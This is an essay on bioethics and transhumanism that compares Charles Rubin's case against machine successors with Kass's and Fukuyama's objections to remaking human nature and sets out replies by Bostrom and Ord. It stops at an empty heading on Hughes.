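# Charles T. Rubin among the bioconservatives: how his critique of AI and transhumanism compares with Kass and Fukuyama, and how transhumanists replied

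## Kass, Fukuyama and the case against remaking human nature, 1997 to 2004

Charles T. Rubin, an American political philosopher and emeritus professor at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh, has argued since 2003 that people who hope to replace human beings with intelligent machines are pursuing human extinction. In "Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man," a 2016 review of one of Rubin's books in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Nathaniel Comfort put him in the same camp as Leon Kass, a physician turned ethicist, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. All three object on moral grounds to remaking human nature by technology, and they came together in the early 2000s through a presidential commission and a small journal.

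Their common opponent is transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to change human beings fundamentally, including their lifespan, minds and bodies. Its goal is the posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans, with capacities so different from ours that "human" no longer fits. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, cites the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that posthumans might exceed us in intelligence about as far as we exceed a beetle or a worm. Enhancement is the use of medical or other technology to raise capacities above the healthy norm rather than to treat illness. For example, a drug used to restore a failing memory would be an enhancement if a student with a good memory took it.

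"Bioconservative" is a label, used mostly by critics, for those who oppose remaking human nature by technology. Porter signals distance from it by writing of "so-called" bioconservatives. Neither Kass's best-known essay nor Fukuyama's article on transhumanism uses the word. This circle seems to have minded "conservative" less, since the second issue of The New Atlantis (2003) carried an essay called "Why Conservatives Care About Biotechnology". The label is convenient, but it obscures that Kass and Fukuyama have quite different reasons for their opposition.

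### Kass on cloning

Kass had opposed genetic engineering since 1967, when he wrote to the Washington Post to criticize the geneticist Joshua Lederberg for recommending human cloning to perpetuate superior genes. He returned to the subject thirty years later because Ian Wilmut and his colleagues had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. He testified before a federal bioethics commission in March 1997 and expanded the testimony into an essay, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, which The New Republic printed that June. A law review then published a lightly revised version, Kass (1998), *The Wisdom of Repugnance*.

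Kass starts from what people say about cloning humans: "offensive", "grotesque", "repulsive". Believers, atheists and scientists, including Wilmut, all say this. Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them, though he adds that this has not always been for the better. He claims only that in what he calls crucial cases, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words.

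Kass supports this with an analogy. He says nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest (even with consent), of mutilating a corpse or of eating human flesh, yet nobody distrusts the horror for that reason. Someone who explained the wrong of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding would seem to have missed the point. Kass puts human cloning on the same list. He concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence that something is being violated, and that anyone who wants to dismiss it as timidity or superstition bears the burden of proof.

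Comfort overstates Kass's position in summarising it as the view that gut revulsion is reason enough to think an innovation wrong. Kass treats revulsion as prima facie evidence, which can be outweighed. But this concession weakens his appeal to repugnance, because if some repugnances are wisdom and others are mere habit, we need a way to tell them apart. He offers no test beyond trying to say what the revulsion protects. His case therefore depends mostly on the reasons he gives in the essay, which the slogan leaves out.

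Those reasons begin with the body. Kass says defenders of cloning treat the body as a tool of the will, whether they see cloning as a neutral technique, an exercise of reproductive rights or a route to better babies. He replies that human beings love and aspire because they have bodies, and are not "intellects and wills unfortunately imprisoned in our bodies". In his view, sexual reproduction unites two family lines in a child whom nobody designed and ties that child to particular people. He asks what kinship would be without its natural grounding, and what identity would be without kinship.

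Sex also ties procreation to death. An organism that buds or divides preserves itself, whereas animals that mate produce their own replacements. Salmon spawn and die without knowing this, but human beings do know it, and Kass thinks that erotic love, parents' hopes for their children and the "higher human possibilities" of deed, speech and song all grow out of that knowledge. In his view, having a child means accepting one's own replacement. Mortality is therefore part of his idea of human dignity, because a life without end would lack what makes people care about more than themselves.

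A friend asked Kass to suppose that humans had always reproduced asexually and that inventors now proposed sex. Would he then have to defend asexuality as natural and profound? Kass answered that there could have been no such humans, because only the lowest forms of life reproduce asexually and higher animals depend on sexuality. The reply is fair, but it changes his justification for sexual reproduction, which now rests on all that it makes possible and much less on its being natural.

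His other main argument rests on the difference between begetting and making. Parents who beget a child give existence to another being out of what they themselves are. People who clone a child do so, in Kass's words, "by what we intend and design", and the maker of an artefact is always its superior. He therefore calls cloning despotic, even when the despot is kind. The parents of an ordinary child have tacitly accepted whatever child it turns out to be, whereas the parents of a clone chose its genotype because someone else had already lived with it.

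Kass thinks that genes matter a great deal, though he does not think they determine a person's fate. He points out a small inconsistency in his opponents' position. They say that a clone of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson, yet they insist that nobody may clone an adult without that adult's consent. Kass argues that if genotype had nothing to do with identity, Gibson would have no reason to object. This weakens the claim about Gibson's clone more than it weakens the case for cloning, since a person might object to a stranger using his cells without believing that the cells are him.

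Kass's policy proposals are narrower than his rhetoric. He does not object in principle to gene therapy, which treats a patient and is guided by a norm of health. He wants an international ban on cloning to produce children, or at least a national one. He would also oppose making cloned embryos for research, because frozen embryos are easy to transport and nobody could control where they ended up. He extends the argument beyond cloning only in his closing pages, to any intervention in body or mind that would change human nature, probably permanently. He says we should not count on being able to repair the damage from such interventions later. By 2001 he was telling Congress much the same in support of a House bill against cloning, warning in *Preventing a Brave New World* of powers that threatened to bring about a "post-human" future.

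### Fukuyama on equal rights

Fukuyama came to the subject from politics. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) he had argued that liberal democracy had no clear rival, partly because it suits human beings as they are. In a talk on *Our Posthuman Future* at the Carnegie Council, Fukuyama (2002) explained how that argument led him to biotechnology. Revolutionary governments from France to Cambodia had tried to remake people and had failed, usually doing horrendous harm, because they misunderstood human nature. But they had only crude tools, such as labour camps, and a real science of the brain and the genome might supply more effective ones. If liberal democracy won because human nature could not be changed, then a technology that changes human nature reopens the question of whether liberal democracy has a rival.

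Fukuyama's central argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) is about equality. He observes that people in modern societies demand equal respect while knowing that they are unequal in talent, looks and money. He argues that this demand makes sense only if, once every accident of birth is stripped away, people still share some essential human quality that deserves a minimum of respect, which he calls Factor X. Because every human has Factor X, believers in liberal equality draw a red line around the whole human race and consider it permissible to cook and eat creatures outside it.

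Factor X is hard to identify. Christians can say that God made man in his image, but that persuades only believers. Kant located human dignity in the capacity for moral choice, but Fukuyama points out that this requires a freedom exempt from natural causes, which few working scientists accept. Darwinism adds another difficulty, since on a Darwinian view a species has no fixed essence. The philosopher David Hull concluded that it would be rash to base human rights on anything as accidental as human nature, and asked why we must all be essentially the same to have rights.

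Fukuyama answers, in the best passage of the chapter, that we need not be the same to have rights, but we do need to be the same in one critical respect "in order to have equal rights". He applies this argument to the geneticist Lee Silver, who wanted parents to take control of their children's genes but feared a future in which a hereditary class, the "GenRich", broke away from everyone else. Fukuyama replies that nothing in Silver's own premises forbids the GenRich from giving themselves superior rights.

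In a passage that the interviewer Joseph Walker quotes in his *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama writes that Factor X is moral choice, reason, language, sociability, sentience, emotions and consciousness combined in a human whole, and cannot be reduced to any one of them. Every member of the species, he writes, has a genetic endowment that allows them to become such a whole. It follows that altering this endowment alters the basis of equal rights.

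This is a strong challenge to egalitarians, because anyone who believes in equality must explain what people are equal in. It is weaker as evidence that Factor X exists. Fukuyama reasons back from our belief in equal dignity to a quality that would justify it, so an opponent can accept the challenge and propose another common quality, one that a non-human might share, as the transhumanist James Hughes later did. Borderline cases are also a problem for Fukuyama. When Walker asked him about Neanderthals in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* (2025), he granted that they pose "a real problem". He suggested that such beings might deserve protection from suffering but perhaps not a vote, depending on which parts of Factor X one takes most seriously. But Factor X was supposed to be a whole that cannot be reduced to its parts, so that we would not have to choose among them.

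The danger Fukuyama feared most was an undramatic one, that genetic engineering would let elites fix their advantages in their children's bodies. He notes that the genetic lottery is unfair to individuals but egalitarian in one sense, because everybody has to play and the wealthiest man may have a good-for-nothing son. In the Carnegie Council talk he borrowed an image from Thomas Jefferson, who had rejoiced that nature made no people with saddles on their backs and no others booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama's concern was that biotechnology could make both. In his account, equal rights had spread as people observed that women and other races did not differ in the ways others had supposed, so those rights could be lost if biotechnology created real differences.

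Two years later the magazine Foreign Policy asked eight writers to name the idea most dangerous to human welfare. Fukuyama chose transhumanism, in an article titled *Transhumanism* (2004), and Bostrom published a reply the same year. Fukuyama repeats that equality might be "the first victim", and asks whether anyone could risk staying behind once some had moved ahead. He then adds an argument that would apply even if everyone received the same improvement. He argues that good and bad traits are linked, so that without aggression we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy there would be no love. Changing one trait would therefore change others in ways that "we will never be able to anticipate". This argument is easier to attack than the one about equality, because "never" is a large claim about what biology can find out, and the article supports it with examples but no evidence.

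Fukuyama therefore wanted the state to regulate biotechnology, steering it towards therapy and away from redesign. He said that he had never been a big fan of regulation and thought the Reagan and Thatcher years were mostly a good thing, but that biotechnology was "a different kettle of fish". Existing bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration had mandates too narrow for the job, and private money paid for much of the research. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?* reports that he proposed a new agency with statutory authority over all research and development in the field, whoever funded it.

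His own discussion of Ritalin shows how hard that agency's work would be. He told the Carnegie audience that attention deficit disorder is the far end of a normal distribution of restlessness. Some children plainly cannot function without the drug, but doctors also prescribe it to many in a grey zone, whom patient parents and interested teachers might have helped instead. The agency would have to draw the line between therapy and enhancement somewhere in that zone.

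Kass and Fukuyama agree most closely about death. Fukuyama called longer life "individually rational and desirable but socially disastrous", because politics, science and career advancement all depend on one generation making way for the next. Kass had reached much the same conclusion, using the examples of salmon and the Garden of Eden. Their other objections are easy to separate. If every couple in a perfectly equal society could afford cloning, Fukuyama's argument from equality would provide little reason to oppose it, but Kass would still find it just as repugnant.

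### The President's Council and The New Atlantis

In a televised address on stem-cell research in August 2001, President George W. Bush announced a President's Council on Bioethics headed by Kass, according to an editor's note on a reprinted article by Kass and Callahan (2001). Kass had previously accused bioethicists on earlier commissions of blessing the inevitable. Fukuyama was also a member of the council, as Bostrom (2004) mentions in *Transhumanism*.

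In 2003 the Council published *Beyond Therapy*, its report on uses of biotechnology that go beyond healing. The report sorted them by the wishes they would serve: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. These uses were harder to argue against than cloning. Few people find the idea of a happy soul repugnant, so an appeal to repugnance is less persuasive, and the critic has to explain what could be wrong with getting something most people want.

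The New Atlantis began publishing in the spring of the same year. The contents list for its first issue includes Kass's essay "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" and one by Rubin on artificial intelligence. The journal also published dissent. In the next issue, the political scientist Larry Arnhart argued that biotechnology would not change our bodies, brains and desires. In the winter of 2004 it ran a group of essays under the headings of *Beyond Therapy*, including one by Rubin on "superior performance". He later contributed a chapter to the Council's volume *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, which The New Atlantis (2008) reprinted. These ties to the journal and the Council give reviewers a reason beyond a similar attitude to group him with Kass and Fukuyama.

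### What they said about machines

Kass and Fukuyama both wrote chiefly about biotechnology. Kass's cloning essay does not mention artificial intelligence, and its central distinction does not transfer easily to AI. Kass objects to turning children into artefacts, but a computer is an artefact from the start, so making one does not degrade it.

Fukuyama thought well of computers. The preface to *Our Posthuman Future*, quoted in Cromartie (2002), calls the information revolution "quite conducive to the spread of liberal democracy", and he told the Carnegie audience that it was right not to regulate information technology very heavily. The book briefly discusses artificial intelligence under the heading of consciousness, in a passage given in Walker's notes. Fukuyama rejects the Turing test, which credits a machine with a mind if its conversation passes for a human being's, because inner experience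 cannot be inferred from outward behaviour. He names the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as people who expect sufficiently complex machines to become conscious. If they are right, he concedes, human beings are nothing more than complicated machines, with serious consequences for human dignity. He considers this very unlikely. He thinks machines will probably come very close to human intelligence, but he cannot see how they would acquire emotions, which he regards as the source of human values.

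In the 2025 interview he said he had expected biotechnology to matter more than information technology, but the internet had proved far more disruptive than he had imagined. He still doubted that machines feel anything, but he now worried that people would give them the power to make life-and-death decisions.

In 2002, Fukuyama asked whether intelligent machines could ever have Factor X, his term for what gives us dignity. He did not ask why a person might want such machines to replace us, whether or not they had Factor X. Moravec wanted something like this, and he is one of the writers Rubin calls "extinctionists" in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, his essay for the first issue of The New Atlantis.

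## Rubin's case against machine successors, 2003 to 2014

Rubin's main examples of extinctionists, thinkers who welcome our replacement by machines, are Moravec and Kurzweil. He says in The New Atlantis that neither is a mere crank. Moravec pioneered mobile robots with support from NASA and the Pentagon, and Kurzweil invented the first text-to-speech systems for the blind. Both expect engineers to scan a human brain and reproduce its circuits in hardware and software, so that the person lives on as a program with backup copies. Moravec also imagines these programs travelling at the speed of light, merging with one another and "converting nonlife into mind". Humans who stayed as they were would lose out to the machines or survive in something like a zoo.

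### The argument of 2003

Rubin's argument has six steps, all of them open to dispute somewhere.

1. The case against the extinctionists should not depend on their technology being impossible. Rubin finds nearly every part of their story doubtful, but anyone who relies on such doubts is betting on the limits of human ingenuity, which nobody knows in advance. He therefore supposes that the machines will work and asks whether the result would be good. This costs him something. Fukuyama doubted that machines would ever feel anything, and if he was right, a universe with only machines in it would be good for nobody. That may be the simplest objection available, and Rubin does not rest his case on it.

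2. The goods on offer are human goods. "First we suffer, then we die," write Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, two more of Rubin's extinctionists, and Moravec resents having drives that are "never completely appeased". Immortality and perfect health attract us because our bodies fail. Robots would not have such bodies, so Rubin doubts that they would prize these things. But a man cured of chronic pain is better off even after he has stopped longing for relief, provided that he is still the same man.

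3. Preserving the pattern of a mind does not preserve the person. Moravec believes that it does, a view he calls "pattern identity": "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." After all, our bodies change a great deal over a lifetime and we still feel like ourselves. Rubin answers that bodily changes also alter our longings and duties, and that a robotic "I" would think far faster, forget nothing and have different senses. The closest comparison he can find is between an adult and the baby in an old photograph, whom the adult has to be told is himself. This does not help him much. Few people think the baby died, and parents want babies to become adults whom no baby could imagine. Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, took a better objection from Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ*, a public statement of the movement's views. If someone makes several copies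 of your uploaded mind, which of them is you?

4. No "we" survives to enjoy the goods. Kurzweil writes that "we will be software", and Rubin asks who "we" are. Moravec helps him here by admitting that uploaded people would have to replace themselves bit by bit to keep up with competitors, until each was "a completely changed being". On Moravec's own account, then, the immortality is temporary, and Rubin hardly needs to refute pattern identity. But people can want good things for beings other than themselves. Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Kass, of all people, thought that having a child means accepting one's own replacement. If the machines are our children, it matters less that they are not us and more whether their world is a good one.

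5. We cannot judge the machines' world to be better than ours. Love, curiosity and compassion are human traits, so we have no grounds for expecting machines to have them. Whatever we say about post-biological life is "merely a projection of our own biological nature".

6. Evolution gives us no duty to step aside. Extinctionists present the victory of machines as the next stage of a process that began with the Big Bang. Rubin replies that no species owes its competitors any help, and that intelligence is only one human quality among many, so nothing obliges us to maximise it at the expense of the rest. This seems right, but it does not affect anyone who favours the machines because their lives would be better, and who never appealed to evolution.

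Rubin's argument depends mainly on the claim that we cannot judge the machines' world. He illustrates it with a large-eyed lemur, which he takes as a distant human ancestor. The lemur could not have imagined a good human life, and if we put it down in our world it would react with "the fear and confusion of a wild animal". Yet we probably share far more with the lemur than our machine descendants would share with us. Someone trying to persuade the lemur to become human could only have made an offer it understood, something like endless fruit and no hawks. Most of us do have plenty of fruit and no trouble with hawks, but we would not name either as what makes life worth living. Moravec and Kurzweil are in much the same position as the lemur's persuader when they promise us backup copies and better sex.

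However, we are the lemur's descendants and do not regret the change. Most people think a human life is better than a lemur's, and the lemur's failure to see this is no evidence against it. So the comparison shows that the lemur had no reason to work towards us, but leaves open whether the world gained anything when we arrived.

In his more careful sentences Rubin claims no more than this, and calls the superiority of the robots' world "an open question". Elsewhere he is less careful and says that "prey" is a likelier label than "parent" for a species that has lost the evolutionary competition. He also predicts a new war of all against all, based on Kurzweil's estimate that about half the robots' computing power would be used for security. If everything we say about post-biological life is projection, then so are these predictions. He could perhaps defend the prediction about prey, since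 it only requires the machines to be indifferent to us, roughly as we have been to lemurs.

Rubin's recommendations in 2003 were mild. He mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy most of their machines in order to stay human, and Butler's suggestion that the time to act may come before machines show what they can do. But he said that trying to limit the power of computers does not seem "very promising", because they are too useful and there is no natural place to stop. Fukuyama, a year earlier, had wanted a state agency to regulate biotechnology. Rubin wanted something closer to education. He hoped that a richer understanding of love, courage and excellence, and of how they depend on our being finite, would make people slower to accept that machines are "just like us" or better. It is hard to see how this would restrain an army or a company that wanted the machines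 for ordinary reasons, and Rubin himself expected military and commercial incentives to drive much of the work.

### Inevitability and diversity

By 2008 Rubin was more hopeful about restraint. Transhumanists often argue that restraint is pointless because rivals will go ahead anyway, leaving us without the cure for a disease they engineer or without a share of the market. Rubin grants that this arms-race logic is powerful, but says that "if it proves anything it proves too much". It would rule out every restriction on dangerous knowledge, and even its supporters accept some restrictions. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote a newspaper article with Bill Joy, a prominent critic of transhumanist hopes, opposing the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had mixed success, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should put the plans on the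 web. Rubin adds that restraint becomes more plausible as more parties agree to it and somebody enforces it.

These examples refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but they give less reason to hope that computers can be limited. Few people have any use for a bomb or a flu genome, whereas Rubin had doubted in 2003 that anyone could limit computers, because everybody wants better ones.

Transhumanists also promise that nobody will have to change. The FAQ predicts a continuum of people with different enhancements, and Max More's *Principles of Extropy*, another of the movement's public statements, calls for an open society in which people try whatever they like. Rubin replies that a commitment to diversity is compatible with human extinction, since a world could contain many kinds of beings and no humans.

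He describes two ways this could come about. The first is competition. Few Americans at the time had a big plasma television and the widest choice of channels, but nearly everyone had some television, and only a tiny fraction refused it on principle. Enhancement might spread in the same way, varying greatly from person to person but with hardly anybody going without. The second is through children. Under the FAQ's approach, the state could stop parents from making a genetic change that drastically curtailed a child's options. Once enhancement had widened everyone else's options, leaving a child unmodified might begin to look like neglect, as refusing a necessary blood transfusion already can.

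The FAQ offers reassurance that enhanced people would not turn on everyone else. It notes that the tallest 90 percent of people could join together to kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but do not. Rubin finds this example bizarre because parents already give short children growth hormone, which suggests to him that society is open to getting rid of short people by making them taller.

Rubin admits that none of this proves humanity would die out. He would also need to say what would be lost if humans disappeared slowly, through free choices that harmed nobody, since this would be very unlike the catastrophe that "extinction" suggests. He gives part of an answer when he discusses the FAQ's proposal to keep what is humane in us and let the merely human go. Compassion is good, he says, because we have separate bodies and can suffer, and we admire the wish to be a better person because becoming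 one is hard and "we can't just buy upgrades". This is plausible for some virtues but less so for curiosity, which is also on the FAQ's list.

### *Eclipse of Man*

In *Eclipse of Man*, Rubin (2014) asks how anyone came to want such a future. Prophets of doom have long expected the end of man as we know him, but for transhumanists it is "the deliberate goal sought". Rubin does not object to Francis Bacon's hope that science would relieve human misery, but he wants to know how that philanthropic project became a misanthropic one. In a passage from the introduction reprinted in *The New Atlantis*, he says that intelligence, pleasure and power may be good in a human setting but become meaningless or destructive outside it.

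His answer begins with the Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher who expected human beings to go on perfecting themselves. Thomas Malthus argued that population presses against scarce resources, which makes growth seem to lead to collapse. Charles Darwin then described a nature that changes through competition and has no goal. In another extract in The New Atlantis, Rubin says that transhumanists reconcile the three by advocating the end of humanity. They agree with the Malthusians that we are heading for disaster if we stay as we are, and with the Darwinians that nature has no purposes we need respect. They can still believe in progress, but only as something achieved by whatever replaces us.

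The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1923 that a biological invention "tends to begin as a perversion and end as a ritual", and gave milk drinking as an example. If so, our disgust at a new technology shows only that it is new. In *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, Rubin (2005) objects that Haldane has no evidence that milk ever disgusted anyone. He adds that even where attitudes have changed, as with birth control, we still have to ask whether the original objections were sound. Rubin asks for the reasons behind the disgust, whereas Kass might have defended the disgust itself.

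In Rubin's own account, a change is progress only if it brings us closer to some goal. Rubin (2009), in *Human Dignity and the Future of Man*, concludes that because transhumanism cannot describe its goal, it "can really promise only change". In *Eclipse of Man*, he looks for a standard in ordinary life. The last chapter discusses Bruegel's *Landscape with the Fall of Icarus*, in which a farmer goes on ploughing while Icarus drowns. Rubin observes that people were already growing food, trading goods and raising disobedient children four thousand years before Bruegel. Because such things last, he argues, we can tell whether an invention has made life better or worse. He welcomes innovation on those terms, but wants us to be modest about predicting its effects, since flawed people will probably build flawed successors. Law & Liberty's *Rebooting Human Nature* raises the worry that respect for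 ordinary life may not dissuade anyone who has fallen for a grand vision. Rubin seems aware of this problem, since he compares transhumanism with Marxism, which offered its followers a place in the vanguard.

The political philosopher Mark Blitz reviewed the book favourably in the Claremont Review of Books, calling Rubin's summaries of other authors "fair, judicious, and critical". But he also challenged the core of the 2003 argument by suggesting that truth, beauty and virtue "cannot change as such", although our appreciation of them may. If he is right, we can judge our successors by whether they know more truth and act more virtuously than we do, and it becomes hard to argue against making them more intelligent. According to a reply in The New Atlantis, beings who could merge their minds and choose whether to die might lose the ability to orient themselves towards truth and virtue. That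 may be so, but the reply concedes that truth and virtue would still be the right standard, and so gives up Rubin's claim that we have no standard for judging the machines' world.

Comfort's review in Issues in Science and Technology was mostly hostile. He thought Rubin had chosen his texts haphazardly and spent a third of the book on plot summaries, and he found the remedy of modesty too subjective to be useful, asking "Scale back to where?" He preferred to argue from humility that, because each advance in biology has exposed more complexity than anyone expected, we would almost surely make a mess of directing our own evolution. Rubin answered in The New Atlantis that the plot summaries filled about nine of the book's 215 pages. He also pointed out that people who overestimate their powers may still be gaining power, and will have to decide what to do with it. I think Rubin has the better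 argument on humility, but he does not say where we should scale back to.

### Rubin beside Kass, Fukuyama and the journal's other writers

In the first issue of The New Atlantis, Kass called the biotechnical pursuit of "perfection" the deepest source of public anxiety about biotechnology. In the journal's 2004 symposium on *Beyond Therapy*, contributors differed considerably about what there was to fear.

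The political scientist Diana Schaub writes about ageless bodies in *Methuselah and Us*. She describes a *Star Trek* episode about a 6,000-year-old man who has seen so many people die that he is ready to kill the whole crew to protect his privacy. Like Kass, she thinks mortality is the foundation of other good things. But she ends in doubt, because people who lived for centuries would still die, and would know it, so they might still turn to children, poetry and faith.

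In his New Atlantis piece on happy souls, Peter Lawler called the control of moods "mission impossible." He predicted that people on mood-brighteners would be more restless than before, and he was not worried that the drugs would make us contented and shallow. Rubin could not take comfort in this, since he had refused to assume that the technology would fail.

In his own New Atlantis piece on superior performance, Rubin considers a crane that the operator controls directly from the brain. Two researchers had speculated that the brain would come to treat such a machine as an extra limb, and Rubin infers that disconnecting it would feel like an amputation. He contrasts this with working a crane by hand: "The difference is that we don't have three hands." He grants that this will never convince people who see the body as a machine. Here he is close to Kass, who also saw having a human body as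 part of human dignity.

| | Kass | Fukuyama | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Cloning, and the pursuit of perfection by biotechnology | Biotechnology that could divide humanity into castes | The wish to replace human beings, above all with machines |
| Ground of objection | The dignity of embodied, mortal life | Equal rights depend on a shared human nature | The promised goods lose their meaning, and nobody is left to enjoy them |
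| Use of intuition | Repugnance is prima facie evidence | Starts from our belief in equal dignity | Little; he asks for reasons |
| Role of religion | Uses the Garden of Eden, but appeals to unbelievers too | Sets it aside because it persuades only believers | Cites the Psalms beside Aristotle, and calls transhumanism a faith |
| Remedy | A ban on cloning to produce children | A regulatory agency | A better understanding of human life and of progress |

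The row on grounds suggests that Rubin mainly criticises transhumanism from within its own aims. A transhumanist may not care about begetting or Factor X, but presumably cares whether anybody will be there to enjoy the immortality. In the 2009 chapter Rubin treats dignity in the same way. Transhumanists say that our dignity lies in freely remaking ourselves. Yet they are also materialists, for whom the brain is a machine that obeys physical laws, and some of them doubt that there is a self. Rubin concludes that their dignity amounts to "a free choice that is likely not free", which refashions a self that probably does not exist. This conclusion needs more argument, since many philosophers think a choice can be free even if physical causes determine it, but he is certainly arguing from his opponents' premises.

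Such arguments fail against a transhumanist who accepts the loss. Moravec had already said that the main benefit of mind transplants was to "coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans" for a while. Bostrom, in a passage Rubin quotes, writes that preserving personal identity "is not everything", and that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile. That position is consistent, but Rubin replies that "worthwhile" may refer to values we cannot yet grasp, so Bostrom is asking for faith. Rubin's demand for reasons is fair, but it does not show that Bostrom is wrong.

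To go further, Rubin needs his own view of what is good in human life. He gives one in the 2009 chapter, where dignity means treating people as they deserve, within real families and institutions, as creatures between beasts and gods. Transhumanists have no particular reason to accept this view, and when Rubin relies on it he is arguing from outside their aims, much as Kass does.

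## The transhumanist replies, 2004 to 2010

Most transhumanist replies to the bioconservatives did not address Rubin. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, named six prominent bioconservative writers, including Kass and Fukuyama but not Rubin. Hughes answered Rubin directly in 2010, in an argument on a blog. Some of the earlier replies, if sound, would also count against Rubin's case.

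### Bostrom on equal rights and dignity

In 2004, Bostrom replied that Fukuyama's argument about equal rights depends on three assumptions: that humans share a unique essence, that only beings with this essence deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. Bostrom doubts that such an essence exists, since the human gene pool keeps changing, but his reply does not depend on this doubt. He argues that if a visitor from outer space had consciousness and moral agency like ours, we would not deny her moral status for lacking a human essence. Fukuyama could define the essence more broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, so that the visitor would have it. But a person with a better memory and a longer life would have it too, so enhancement would no longer threaten anybody's rights.

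This counts against the claim that only humans can have equal rights. Fukuyama also asked what would stop an enhanced class from claiming superior rights. Bostrom replies that liberal equality has always meant equality under the law among people of unequal ability, and that enhanced people could share in it. That is possible, but he does not explain why they would accept equal rights instead of claiming superior ones.

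In his 2005 paper, Bostrom separates two fears. One is that being posthuman might itself be degrading, as Kass thought when he predicted that mastery of human nature would lead to something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that Huxley's characters are not posthumans, because they have ordinary bodies and lifespans and their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds. He then distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence or nobility, which people have to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both kinds and might be nobler than any of us.

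Rubin could agree with that, because he had left the question open. Bostrom adds that we would already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, and that cities and telephones have not degraded us. But hunter-gatherers loved, raised children and feared death much as we do, which gives us common ground for judging the change. Rubin objects that machines might share none of this with us.

The other fear is violence between humans and posthumans. The lawyer George Annas and two colleagues thought each might try to exterminate the other, so they wanted the world to treat cloning and inheritable genetic changes as "crimes against humanity". Bostrom replies that modern societies already contain people of very different abilities, and that laws and institutions stop the strong from enslaving the weak. He adds that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white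 people, and he sees no reason why recognising posthumans should lower anyone else's status.

These precedents are less reassuring than Bostrom suggests. As Fukuyama had noted, the excluded groups did not differ in the ways others had supposed. They could also strike or rebel. Posthumans would in fact differ from us, and if they were much stronger, they would decide whom to recognise.

Bostrom does consider a being powerful enough to take over the planet, and says that superintelligent machines might raise this concern in a few decades. He says anyone who wanted to build one would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations and make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternative. He then sets the scenario aside as science fiction for now, though it had been Rubin's main subject in 2003 and Bostrom himself later wrote about it at length.

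### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60 percent of those with reliable service preferred their existing combination of price and reliability, as did about 58 percent of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6 percent of either group preferred the other group's combination.

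Their test is for people who think that raising some trait, such as intelligence, would have bad consequences overall. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they have to explain why the present level is best. Few of the many possible levels of intelligence can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if ours were one.

They then imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply, that nobody can remove it, and that it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up the loss, and surely we should use it. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than people were before the disaster. Should we put poison in the water to prevent this? If that would be absurd, then the higher level of intelligence is better, and we had reason to use the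 therapy even without the poison.

An opponent might say that evolution has already found the best level, that the transition would be costly, or that the risks are too great. The poison story is meant to answer all these objections, because anyone who refuses to put the poison back has presumably weighed them already. The argument is persuasive for modest gains in intelligence. The test also challenges Kass's Council, which worried about longer lives in *Beyond Therapy* but said it would not wish for shorter ones. But Bostrom and Ord accept that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test, because he objects to parents' control over their children's traits and seems to want less of it than they have now. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that critics can meet its burden of proof in a way the two missed.

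Bostrom and Ord's reversal test does not apply to Rubin's objection to machine successors. In the test, the level of a trait is plotted against the goodness of its consequences, and anyone who thinks the present level is best must explain why. Rubin never says that our present intelligence is ideal, so he has nothing to explain. He doubts that anyone can draw the graph for beings who may not share our love or curiosity. The test also applies only to continuous parameters, and replacing a person with a machine is not a change along one scale. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes.

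They do, however, come close to discussing Rubin's lemur. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of ours, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or humour, and Bostrom and Ord conclude that this sort of uncertainty is a strong consideration in favour of enhancement. But the example relies on hindsight. We count poetry as a gain and know that this case turned out well, whereas the tribe would have had to allow for bad surprises too.

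Another of their footnotes is harder for Rubin to answer. In it, the poisoning, therapy and recovery happen repeatedly, until average intelligence is far above ours, though at no stage would anyone have wanted to stop. Rubin could reply that people's standards shift a little each time, so that those at the end approve of a life that those at the start would have rejected. But our standards also shift as we grow up, and Bostrom and Ord point out that nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up. This is a good reply to Rubin's worries about gradual enhancement, but it does much less to defend Moravec, who wanted machines to take over from us whether or not anyone got there by small steps.

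### Hughes and the personhood view

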